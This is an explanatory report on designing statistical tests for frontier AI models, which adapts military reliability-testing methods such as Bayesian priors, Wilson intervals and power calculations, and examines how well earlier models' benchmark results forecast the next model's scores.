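# Statistical test design for AI systems without a track record of prior versions

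## How test planners use earlier versions of a system

Test and evaluation means trying out a system under chosen conditions to learn how well it performs and whether it is good enough for its purpose. Engineers do it for aircraft, vehicles, weapons and software. They rely on statistics because trials cost money and chance affects every result. Most new systems are revisions of older ones, so planners also use the older system's results to help decide how many trials to run, under which conditions, and how to interpret the outcome.

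AI developers and outside evaluators now run similar tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, to find out such things as whether a model can break into a computer network. The results inform release decisions. But a new model can differ from its predecessor in ways nobody has listed, so a test planned as if for a revised missile may be badly planned. How badly depends on which parts of the plan rely on the earlier version and how heavily they do so.

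### Trials, estimates and errors

One example is a missile that the US Army tested in two successive versions. *A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations* (Griffiths and Thompson, 2014) reports that the first version, Increment A, succeeded in 116 of 124 trials. Increment B had an upgraded payload but was otherwise the same.

A trial is one attempt, here one firing. The testers want to know the share of firings that would succeed over an endless run, which they can't observe, so they estimate it from the trials they have. Increment A succeeded in 116 of 124 trials, or 93.5%. The testers also compute a confidence interval, a range produced by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The Wilson interval, a standard procedure for yes-or-no results, gives 88% to 97% for Increment A. Increment B succeeded in six of its first seven trials,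 for which the same procedure gives 49% to 97%, a range too wide to be of much use.

The formula in most introductory textbooks does worse. It assumes that estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies when samples are large. For six successes in seven trials, it puts the upper limit at 112%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) documents the same failure in small tests of language models and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. In a comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), nominal 95% Wilson intervals from 15 yes-or-no results covered the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the basic bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results.

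A Type I error rejects a test's starting hypothesis when it is true, and a Type II error fails to reject it when it is false. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* defines power as the probability of avoiding a Type II error. This is the chance that the test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. In an acceptance test for a missile, the starting hypothesis is that the missile is not good enough, so a Type I error accepts a bad missile and a Type II error rejects a good one. When evaluators test an AI model for a dangerous ability, they start from the hypothesis that the model is at or above the danger threshold, so a Type I error wrongly clears the model.

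Griffiths and Thompson gave 20 rounds as the length of a classical demonstration test for Increment B that allows no failures. If the new missile is exactly as reliable as the old one, at 93.5%, it passes with probability 0.935²⁰, or about 26%, so the test rejects a missile of that quality about three times out of four. If 89% counts as unacceptable (a figure chosen here for illustration), a missile that bad still passes about 10% of the time. More trials would improve both numbers, but each trial destroys a missile, so planners look for information elsewhere.

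### What a plan takes from the last version

Planners use the earlier version's success rate to estimate the new version's success rate and the variance of its results, which measures how much they scatter. For a single yes-or-no trial with success rate p, the variance is p(1−p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and small near 0 or 1. The standard error is the standard deviation, or square root of the variance, of an estimate. A planner who expects a 93.5% success rate and wants a standard error of 5 percentage points needs about 25 trials. If the true rate is 50%, the test needs 100 trials, and running only 25 gives a standard error of 10 points, twice what the planner wanted.

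For measurements such as miss distance or time to failure, planners can't calculate the variance from the success rate, as they can for yes-or-no results. They could estimate it from the test data, but they need an estimate before the test to plan it. The National Academies' *Examples of Combining Information*, from a 2004 study of the Army's Stryker vehicle, lists the usual substitutes: development tests, pilot studies, and variances from similar systems, all adjusted by engineering judgment.

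Planners also learn from earlier versions which conditions matter. In the Stryker example, they wanted to compare the vehicle with a baseline across four conditions, each with two settings: mission, combat intensity, terrain, and which pair of infantry companies took part. Testing both vehicles in every combination takes 32 runs. If the planners already know that the companies respond to the other conditions in much the same way, and that mission, intensity and terrain have no three-way joint effect, they can learn what they need from a carefully chosen half of those runs, or 16. But the half-size design cannot separate the joint effect of mission and intensity from the joint effect of terrain and company pair. If the companies do react differently to terrain, the analysis will wrongly attribute that difference to mission and intensity.

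*Combining Information in Staged Development*, a later National Academies study of weapons that the Pentagon buys in stages, gives a longer list. It suggests using earlier stages to learn which conditions did not matter, how performance varied with conditions, when failures occurred (early defects or late wear), and how variable the results were, which planners need to estimate to divide trials among scenarios. It adds that earlier results can show which scenarios should get extra trials. The study found that military testers already did much of this, but informally and inconsistently.

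### Turning old results into a prior

So far, planners have used the old version's results only to design the test, not to analyze the new version's results. Bayesian methods use the old results in the analysis too. The analyst uses those results to set a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown success rate before the new data are in, and then combines it with the new results to get the updated distribution, called the posterior.

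The usual prior for a success rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) acts much like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures, and its mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*). After *s* new successes and *f* new failures, it becomes Beta(*a*+*s*, *b*+*f*). Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and analysts use it when they want to bring in almost no outside knowledge.

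Updating a Beta(1, 1) prior with Increment A's 116 successes and 8 failures gives Beta(117, 9). The Army's evaluators could have used that as their prior for Increment B, but this would have treated trials of the two missiles as exchangeable, meaning similar enough that before seeing the data one has no reason to expect either to do better. That assumption is reasonable within Increment A, but it was doubtful across versions because the evaluators had not yet tested the new payload. So Griffiths and Thompson chose Beta(16, 2.03). Both distributions peak at 93.5%, but theirs has ten times the variance and counts for about 18 trials rather than 126. It gives a 95% probability that the success rate is between 74% and 98%.

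After six successes and one failure with the new missile, the distribution was Beta(22, 3.03), with a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of 6 points. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior would have given a standard deviation of 13 points, so using the old missile's record cut it by about half. The next 31 firings all succeeded. By then the old record made little difference, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points using it and 3.4 without it.

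The evaluators also used the updated distribution to relax the final test. Over the same 20 rounds, a Bayesian plan could allow one failure, while the classical plan allowed none. That raises the chance of passing from 26% to 62% for a missile that is 93.5% reliable, and from 10% to 34% for one that is 89% reliable. A prior that expects success makes the test easier for every missile, good or bad, so relaxing the test is justified only if the prior is sound.

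Widening the prior makes the estimate respond more to failures in the new trials. If the new payload had failed in ten of its first 20 trials, the full-weight prior, Beta(117, 9), would still have given a mean success rate of 87%, while the widened prior would have given 68%. Both estimates are too high if the true rate is 50%.

### The night-vision upgrade

Griffiths and Thompson widened a single number. Most systems perform differently under different conditions, and an upgrade may change some of those differences and leave others alone. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) works through the simplest such case. Testers have tried a system in sun and rain, by day and by night, and performance Y follows

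Y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where x₁ marks the weather, x₂ marks day or night, and ε is chance variation. If x₁ is 1 in rain and x₂ is 1 at night, then β₀ is performance on a sunny day, β₁ is the change that rain makes and β₂ is the change that darkness makes. The model has no interaction, which means that rain costs the same amount by day as by night.

Now the developer adds night vision. Engineers see no reason why it should alter the effect of rain, so the planner uses the old estimate of β₁ as the mean of the new prior and keeps its old variance. For the effect of darkness, the planner keeps the old estimate as the mean if it still seems unbiased, but inflates the variance by a factor that reflects how relevant the old data seem. If the old data seem useless, the planner uses a noninformative prior, one that favors no value in particular. If night vision can only help, the planner can instead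 use the old night-versus-day comparison as a lower bound. The planner then assigns most of the trials to learning about darkness and few to rain, using either judgment or optimal design methods.

A hypothetical example shows how much data from an old version can improve precision. Suppose the old version succeeded in 80% of 200 daytime trials, and the new version gets 40 trials and succeeds in about 60% of those at night. If planners split the 40 trials evenly between day and night and analyze them alone, the standard error of the day-night gap in success rates is 14 percentage points. Adding the old daytime results reduces it to 11. Running all 40 trials at night and relying on the old results for daytime performance reduces it to 8.

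That last step removes the only trials that could have exposed a mistake. Suppose the new sensor's added weight has cut daytime success to 65%. No trial would reveal the drop, and the analyst would report a gap of 20 points, give or take 8, when the real gap is 5. Running a handful of daytime trials guards against this error and adds little work.

The National Research Council then relaxed the example's assumptions. An upgrade may add conditions that the old test didn't cover, as when the earlier system had no night vision and nobody tested it after dark. The planner then gives the new parameters a noninformative prior and keeps what is known about daylight performance. If testers add a new measure, such as collateral damage, they have to model how it relates to the old ones. If the new part's effect simply adds to the old system's, planners can analyze the two separately and devote most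 of the trials to the new part, with a few more to check for interactions.

Borrowing information from earlier versions assumes that the old equation still describes the new system, apart from a few coefficients. The Council warned that if the way performance depends on conditions changes arbitrarily, "there is no linkage to borrow information from earlier stages of development." For example, a gun whose accuracy used to fall steadily with distance might now stay accurate out to some range and then lose its accuracy all at once. Inflating the variance of the old slope does not help, because the new gun has no corresponding slope to estimate.

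Checking old data against new is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The National Academies' Stryker study points out that when samples are small, such checks miss even moderate differences between the two sets of results. Testers most want to borrow old data when samples are small.

### The Pentagon's rules for priors

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic trials of US weapons. Its short guidance note for planners, *Bayesian Methods*, distinguishes between using old data to design a test and using them to analyze it. According to the office, testers should always use prior data to help choose which conditions to test. In the analysis, old data may carry more weight the more relevant they are to the new test. The test plan must state in advance where the prior comes from and how it will enter the analysis, and the analyst should then check how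 much the conclusions change under other priors. The office rules out extremely informative priors "which allow virtually no learning" from the new test.

An example from the Stryker study shows the problem that prohibition is meant to prevent. Experts believe that a system fails about 5% of the time and almost certainly less than 25%, and the analyst encodes this as a Beta(2, 38) prior, where the first parameter counts failures and the second successes. If 20 trials produce no failures, the posterior mean is 3.3%, which is more sensible than the raw estimate of 0%. If they produce ten failures, the posterior is Beta(12, 48), and its mean is 20% even though half the trials failed, because the prior carries as much weight as 40 trials. Under that prior, ten failures had a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so the analyst should have gone back to the experts to ask what their 5% was based on.

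As safeguards, Sieck and Kolsti (2023), in *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, suggested that a decision maker ask when the team wrote the prior, how much it weighs against the planned number of trials, and whether the decision changes if a noninformative prior replaces it. The team should write the prior before anyone sees the results and record that all parties agreed to it. If replacing the prior changes the decision, they argued, the test has not collected enough data. In the example above, Beta(1, 1) gives a failure rate of 50% and the experts' prior gives 20%, so by that standard testing should continue.

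Old results can also make a system look better than it is for reasons unrelated to the upgrade. The National Research Council reported that weapons typically run two to four times longer before their first failure in development tests than in operational tests, where soldiers use them under realistic conditions. Griffiths and Thompson, describing a device against roadside bombs, said that Army evaluators usually plan for a 10% drop in mean time between failures from development to operational testing. The two measures are not identical, but the Council's figures imply a drop of half or more, so a prior that assumed a 10% drop would be much too optimistic for a system that behaved as the Council described. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0* therefore calls for plans to state the conditions under which outside data are acceptable and to score failures in those data by the same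 rules as in the operational test.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires planners to assess how much independent testing each decision needs and how much data they can reuse from earlier tests. The department's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) requires testers to re-examine previously accepted data if later hardware or software changes may have affected it. For software that changes every few weeks, testers could have to re-examine nearly all their earlier data.

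### What carries over to a frontier model

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, excludes generative AI, such as language models and image generators, until test procedures for it mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves generative AI to future releases. Even for simpler AI, the guidebook states that unpredictable outputs and rapid configuration changes make it hard to generalize from particular tests.

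Most of all, the evaluator lacks a list of what changed. The Army could widen one prior with some confidence because it knew that only the payload was new, and the night-vision planner could leave β₁ unchanged because engineers understand how rain affects cameras. Developers of AI models may change the training data, the training method and the size of the model all at once. According to the guidebook, the parameters of a trained model also generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem it solves, so nobody can identify the part that stayed the same. The evaluator therefore cannot rule out the arbitrary change that the National Research Council treated as an extreme case.

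Successive models are not exchangeable, since everyone expects the newer one to be better, and the evaluator has to estimate from data how much better it is. Test tasks also become less useful as models improve. METR, an independent evaluator that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind its original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build new ones as models advanced. Models tested before a task was created have no results on it from those tests.

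Much of this planning is still possible without an earlier version. The variance of a yes-or-no result never exceeds one quarter, so 100 independent trials keep the standard error at or below 5 percentage points for any model. A planner with no history can size the test for that worst case. This takes extra trials, but they usually cost far less than missiles. Wilson intervals and the Beta(1, 1) prior also need no earlier version. Testers can fire a missile only once, but evaluators can often rerun an old model on the new tasks under the same conditions and scoring rules. DOT&E asks for this kind of comparison, which weapons testers seldom get.

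The record of earlier models is still useful for choosing test conditions, provided that planners use it only to add conditions. If changing the prompt wording or giving access to a web browser made a large difference to the last model's results, the new test should vary that condition. A lack of effect on the last model is only weak evidence that a condition won't matter now, and dropping it would repeat the mistake of skipping the daytime trials. The lower bound from the night-vision example also applies here. An evaluator who assumes that the new model is at least as capable as the old one may be wrong, since models sometimes get worse at particular things, but in a test for dangerous abilities that error produces a false alarm rather than a false clearance.

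## How well earlier AI models predict the next one

A test plan needs some forecast of how much better the next model will be. Public results show both steady gains from one release to the next and sudden jumps. The last few models give a usable forecast if scores rise steadily, but if scores jump, a plan built on that forecast may consist of tasks that are far too easy, or fail to test an ability that has just appeared.

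### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, every frontier model it tried scored below 1%, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

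These scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's models do much better with an adapter that also preserves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. A change of setup can therefore look like a jump in ability. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, switching on two such settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the test's public games. Scores also depend on reasoning effort. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. But the adapter cannot explain the whole rise, since GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor by 55 points on the standard setup.

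ARC Prize, which designed the test, had predicted that AI models would need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. But with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. If so, models will tend to do either badly or well at a given game, with little in between.

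The same change of model, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, made less difference on two security tests. The score rose from 30.3% to 42.4% on ExploitGym and from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI results listed by Willison, a software developer who writes about new models.

### Averages and frontiers

Measures that combine many tests change more smoothly than single tests do. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). In every group of models they found with a complete set of scores, two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation. The larger factor is general capability, and models that rank higher on it tend to score higher on 131 of the 133 benchmarks.

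An index built from such scores is smooth partly because averaging shrinks the effect of any single test. If one of 40 equally weighted tests jumps by 55 points and the others don't change, the average rises by 1.4 points. So a steady index is no evidence against a jump on the one test an evaluator cares about.

Capability frontiers are another smooth measure. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how high models score for the amount of computation used in their initial training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie at or above 98% of the models in one period, then checked it against models from the next three months. On four benchmarks, the share at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. That margin is wide for a curve that should have 2% of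 models above it, because it allows anything from 0% to 4%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models scored above the curve more often than intended, most clearly in the earliest comparison.

All of these were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Zhang and colleagues tested the curves only within the range of training computation their data already covered. A new frontier model may well lie outside that range, and outside evaluators often can't tell because developers seldom publish how much computation they used. In a sample of 62 models, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no public estimate of training computation for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Even when the amount is known, the curve gives a rough ceiling for models trained with that much computation, not a forecast for a particular model.

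### Jumps that depend on the scoring rule

A scoring rule with a sharp threshold can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *p*⁵⁰. A model that is 90% reliable on each step passes 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% at 95% reliability and 60.5% at 99%. These pass rates are close to the ARC-AGI-3 scores, but there is no evidence that ARC-AGI-3 works this way.

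Whether a rise counts as a jump also depends on the scale. Statisticians often convert a rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scores look like this:

| Model | Score | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 | +2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 0.9 | +0.3 |

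GPT-6 Astra's rise in log-odds was about as large as the one before it. A forecaster who expected the previous change to repeat would therefore have come closer using log-odds, which gives 59%, than percentage points, which gives 15%. However, repeating the log-odds change once more gives 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3%. The list also mixes two developers and leaves out models in between, so it can't establish a trend on either scale.

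Rescaling doesn't help an evaluator whose decision depends on the thresholded score. If the danger is that a model completes a 50-step attack on a computer network, a rise in its success rate from 0.5% to 60.5% is a real change in danger, however gradually the steps improved. Measuring the steps gives some warning, but the forecast for the whole attack remains poor. If the evaluator predicts 97% reliability per step, give or take two points, the predicted pass rate for the whole attack ranges from 8% to 61%.

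### A forecasting test on 27 new models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress to predict the missing scores in their table. It converts percentages to log-odds, then adds the overall average, the amounts by which the model's and the benchmark's known scores differ from that average, and a correction based on two factors fitted to the whole table. When they hid half of each model's scores at random, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

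That test is easier than real forecasting because the table still contains models released after the one being predicted. A stricter test covered 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, and its period was chosen before any errors were examined. For each model, BenchPress was fitted only to models released earlier. It was then given 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores, picked at random, and predicted the others. This was done ten times per setting.

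| Scores revealed | Median error, all 27 models | Median error, three models with the most scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 points | 9.1 points |
| 5 | 4.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |

The last column checks the column before it, using figures calculated here from their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The check is needed because they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so once ten of them count as zeros, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones, half a point. The three models in the last column had at least 65 scores each, so the zeros affect their medians less. Most of the gain from one revealed score to five remains in the last column, but only about half of the gain from five to ten does.

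Zeng and Papailiopoulos concluded that a small seed evaluation (a few early scores from the new model) improves predictions more than additional historical models do. Their results for individual models support this. BenchPress had 23 to 34 older models to learn from for the nine earliest targets, and 48 to 59 for the nine latest. With one score revealed, the median error was 9.2 points for the early group and 7.5 for the late group, though this comparison is rough because the groups contain different models. Revealing four more scores cut the median error by much more, from 9.2 points to 4.8 across all 27 targets.

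The predictions also depend on which older models the table contains. In a separate experiment, BenchPress predicted the newest third of the models better when it learned from the middle third than from the oldest third. Removing models with very similar score patterns made predictions worse. Removing all the other models from the same developer made no clear difference, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a developer's last model is the best guide to its next one.

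Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not report results for a model with no scores, which is the situation anyone planning its first test faces. A single score may not help much. In their test that hid scores at random, predicting each benchmark's average gave a median error of about 10 points, close to BenchPress's 9.2 for new models with one score revealed. A sensible plan would start with a few cheap, varied tests and settle the rest of the design afterwards.

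Errors will probably be larger than these for tests of dangerous abilities, because most scores in the table come from mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. The typical benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match in the table, but a set of safety tests had the weakest match, at 0.62. The 27 models also predate ARC-AGI-3 and the GPT-6 series. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of scores is unlike any other model's.

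### New models and randomly hidden ones

Researchers often test a forecasting method by hiding the scores of randomly chosen models and predicting them. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) compared this with predicting the scores of models that came later. He measured accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation in the unknown scores that the predictions explain. *R*² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

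Smola fitted his method to the 30 models in the first release of HELM Lite, a public collection of language-model results, and predicted the results of 61 later models from five benchmarks. *R*² was 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 he got from random splits of the same sizes. But that calculation used the old models' average as its baseline, so a method could raise its *R*² just by predicting that the new models were better across the board. Measured against the new models' own average, *R*² was 0.37, which is 0.31 lower than for the random splits. The method was much better at predicting the overall improvement than at predicting which new models would do well on which tasks.

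The failure was larger on results from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark scores, where the new models scored far above the old ones. When Smola split the models at January 2025 and applied the same correction, *R*² was −0.96, and none of the methods he tried got above zero. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, he found no loss of accuracy for newer models, but only on the uncorrected measure. Each of these results comes from a single split into old and new models, without error bars, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Smola also held out whole families of models, such as all the Llama models. On eight of 11 data sets, accuracy was lower for unseen families than for randomly hidden models.

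Forecast errors measured by hiding models' results at random are likely to be too small to use for planning. An evaluator should collect errors only from forecasts that predict each model using models released before it.

### From past errors to a planning distribution

A planning distribution assigns probabilities to the scores a new model might get, so that the evaluator can choose tasks and numbers of trials that work across the likely range. The evaluator does not use it to analyze the results. To build one, the evaluator forecasts the score of each past release from what was known at the time, then subtracts the forecast from the actual score. The planning distribution is the spread of those errors, centered on the forecast for the new model. If scores are near 0% or 100%, it is better to convert scores and forecasts to log-odds before subtracting.

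The BenchPress results give a rough idea of how wide the forecast range should be. With one score revealed, about half the errors were under 9.2 points. If errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 13.6 points, and a forecast of 50% has a 95% range of 23% to 77%.

A bell curve probably underestimates the chance of large errors. The median error varied from 4.3 points for GPT-5 nano to 14.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the planner doesn't know in advance how predictable the next model will be. Mixing bell curves of different widths produces more extreme errors than a single curve. Student's *t* distribution, a bell-like curve with heavier tails, allows for this. With three degrees of freedom (fewer make the tails heavier) and the same median error, the 95% range is 12% to 88%. The chance that the model scores at least 40 points above its forecast rises from about 1 in 600 to 1 in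 45.

Past releases include too few extreme cases to determine which of these curves is right. If the next release were exchangeable with *n* earlier ones, its error would have a 1/(*n*+1) chance of being the largest, or 1 in 28 after 27 releases and 1 in 8 after seven. To set a limit that the next error has only a 1% chance of exceeding, without assuming the shape of the curve, the evaluator would need 99 past releases. The 27 models in the BenchPress test also provide less evidence than 27 separate cases would, because they include three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and sibling models may well produce similar errors.

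Many records are much shorter. In Costa's sample, only seven models had both an estimate of training computation and a time horizon, METR's task-length rating. When a new version of a test replaces the old one, forecasters need models that took both to convert scores between them. Costa examined two such conversions, based on six and seven models. With so few models, forecasters could reliably detect an error in the conversion's assumed slope only if it was about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% error would take 23 to 31 models.

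The data can't determine how likely very large forecast errors are, so the planner has to judge how much probability to add for a jump. One way is to give the *t* distribution 80% of the weight and spread the other 20% evenly over every score from 0% to 100%. A score above 50% then has at least a 10% chance, however low the forecast. For example, repeating the previous rise in percentage points gave a forecast of 15% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. With the same error sizes, and any score below zero counted as zero, the chance of a score of 62.7% or more is about 1 in 4,000 under the bell curve, 1 in 70 under the *t* distribution and 1 in 12 under the mixture.

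No record of past releases justifies choosing 20% over 5% or 40%. If the distribution is too wide, the evaluator prepares some tasks and trials that turn out to be unnecessary. But if it is too narrow, the new model may solve every task, and the evaluator learns only that the model's ability is above the range of the test.

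## Choosing what to measure and how many trials to run

The number of trials a test needs depends on the decision it will inform. An evaluator who is only reporting a score needs enough trials for a narrow confidence interval. One choosing between two models needs enough to detect a difference that matters, and one showing that a model is below a danger threshold needs enough that the test would rarely pass a dangerous model. A wrong forecast has different consequences in each case, so the evaluator should identify the decision before using any formula.

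### Starting from the hypothesis of danger

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds on at least 20% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and a new model's true success rate is 50%. The evaluator expects a weak model and runs only five tasks. If the starting hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, a test with the usual 5% error rate rejects it only after four or five successes. This model gets that many 19% of the time. The other 81% of the time, the result is "no significant evidence of danger", which a hurried reader will take to mean the model is safe. With a single task, the test could not reject the hypothesis even if the model succeeded.

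The evaluator should instead start from the hypothesis that the model's success rate is at or above 20%, and clear the model only if they can reject that hypothesis. Five tasks are then too few to clear any model, since a model with a success rate of exactly 20% fails all five 33% of the time. The smallest test that can clear a model has 14 tasks, and the model must fail all of them; the next section covers tests of that kind. With 100 tasks, the evaluator can clear a model that succeeds on 13 or fewer.

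| True success rate | Chance that the 100-task test clears the model |
|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 20% | 4.7% |
| 50% | practically zero |

A jump can't raise the risk of false clearance above 4.7%, however wrong the forecast was, as long as the tasks are a fair and independent sample. The forecast affects only the power, which here is the chance of clearing a model that deserves it. For a threshold *p*₀ and an expected success rate *p*₁, the approximate number of tasks is

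n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where 1.645 sets the false-clearance rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With a threshold of 20%, the test needs about 83 tasks if the model's true rate is 10% and about 368 if it is 15%. An evaluator who plans for 10% and meets a model at 15% will usually fail to clear it, which costs time but releases nothing dangerous.

Regulators in other fields have made the same switch. Under the European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, field studies start from the assumption that a pesticide does harm, because earlier tests failed to rule that out. *The use of statistical tools in field testing* explains that, in trials of genetically modified crops, the same assumption makes whoever wants to demonstrate safety responsible for running a large enough experiment.

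None of this helps if the threshold is in the wrong place. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of bioweapons, where evaluators can't directly observe whether a model would let an amateur build one, but can test whether it helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Developers therefore set a safety buffer, raising an alert before the real threshold by a margin measured in computation or months of progress. A buffer measured in months assumes that ability grows at a fairly steady pace, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that this assumption can fail badly.

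### This benchmark, or all tasks like it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the tasks in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all tasks of the same kind, of which the test's tasks are a sample. Each is an estimand, a quantity that a test is meant to estimate. When testing for dangerous abilities, evaluators nearly always want generalized accuracy, because an attacker won't stick to the tasks in the benchmark.

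Keller and colleagues compared benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy using 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The estimates were much the same, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also account for chance variation in which tasks were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without any clear difference on tasks of that kind in general.

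Extra tasks and extra trials reduce different parts of the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, split the variance of a score into differences between tasks and chance variation on the same task. If *x* is the model's chance of success on a task, σ² is the average variance of a single trial around that chance, and the model gets *K* trials at each of *n* tasks, then

(standard error)² = (Var(x) + σ²/K) / n

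For benchmark accuracy, the Var(*x*) term drops out, because the tasks are fixed. In Miller's example the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes Var(*x*) 1/12 and σ² 1/6. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Plan | Total trials | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 trial each | 100 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 tasks, 4 trials each | 400 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
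| 100 tasks, 16 trials each | 1,600 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 400 tasks, 1 trial each | 400 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In the example, 400 trials on different tasks estimate generalized accuracy with a smaller standard error than 1,600 trials on the same 100 tasks. In general, for any model and a fixed total number of trials, spreading the trials over more independent tasks never increases the standard error, so an evaluator can follow this rule without data from an earlier version. Repeating tasks makes sense when they are much harder to write than trials are to run.

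The benefit of repeating trials depends on the model and the tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, describes two parts of BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some than others, so extra trials would have added little. On questions about logical fallacies, the differences between questions were smaller, and the models were less consistent on each one.

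AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, vary a good deal from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each of 12 combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps), the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of similar ones, its estimated accuracy on such tasks in general has a standard error of 2.1 points after one run and 1.6 after ten, and more runs on the same tasks could not reduce it below 1.5.

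Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, does not replace repeated trials. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw runs differ at temperature zero, where outputs should in theory be identical. Miller advised against lowering the temperature because it can increase the variance between tasks. On true-or-false questions, a model that would have been right 60% of the time is always right at temperature zero, and one that would have been right 40% of the time is always wrong. If the chances of a right answer are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, this triples the variance between tasks. Lowering the temperature also changes the behavior that the evaluator set out to measure.

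Repeated trials are also needed when the quantity being estimated involves several attempts. The agent that averaged 34.4% solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If an attacker can keep trying until something works, 52.9% is closer to the risk than the 34.4% average.

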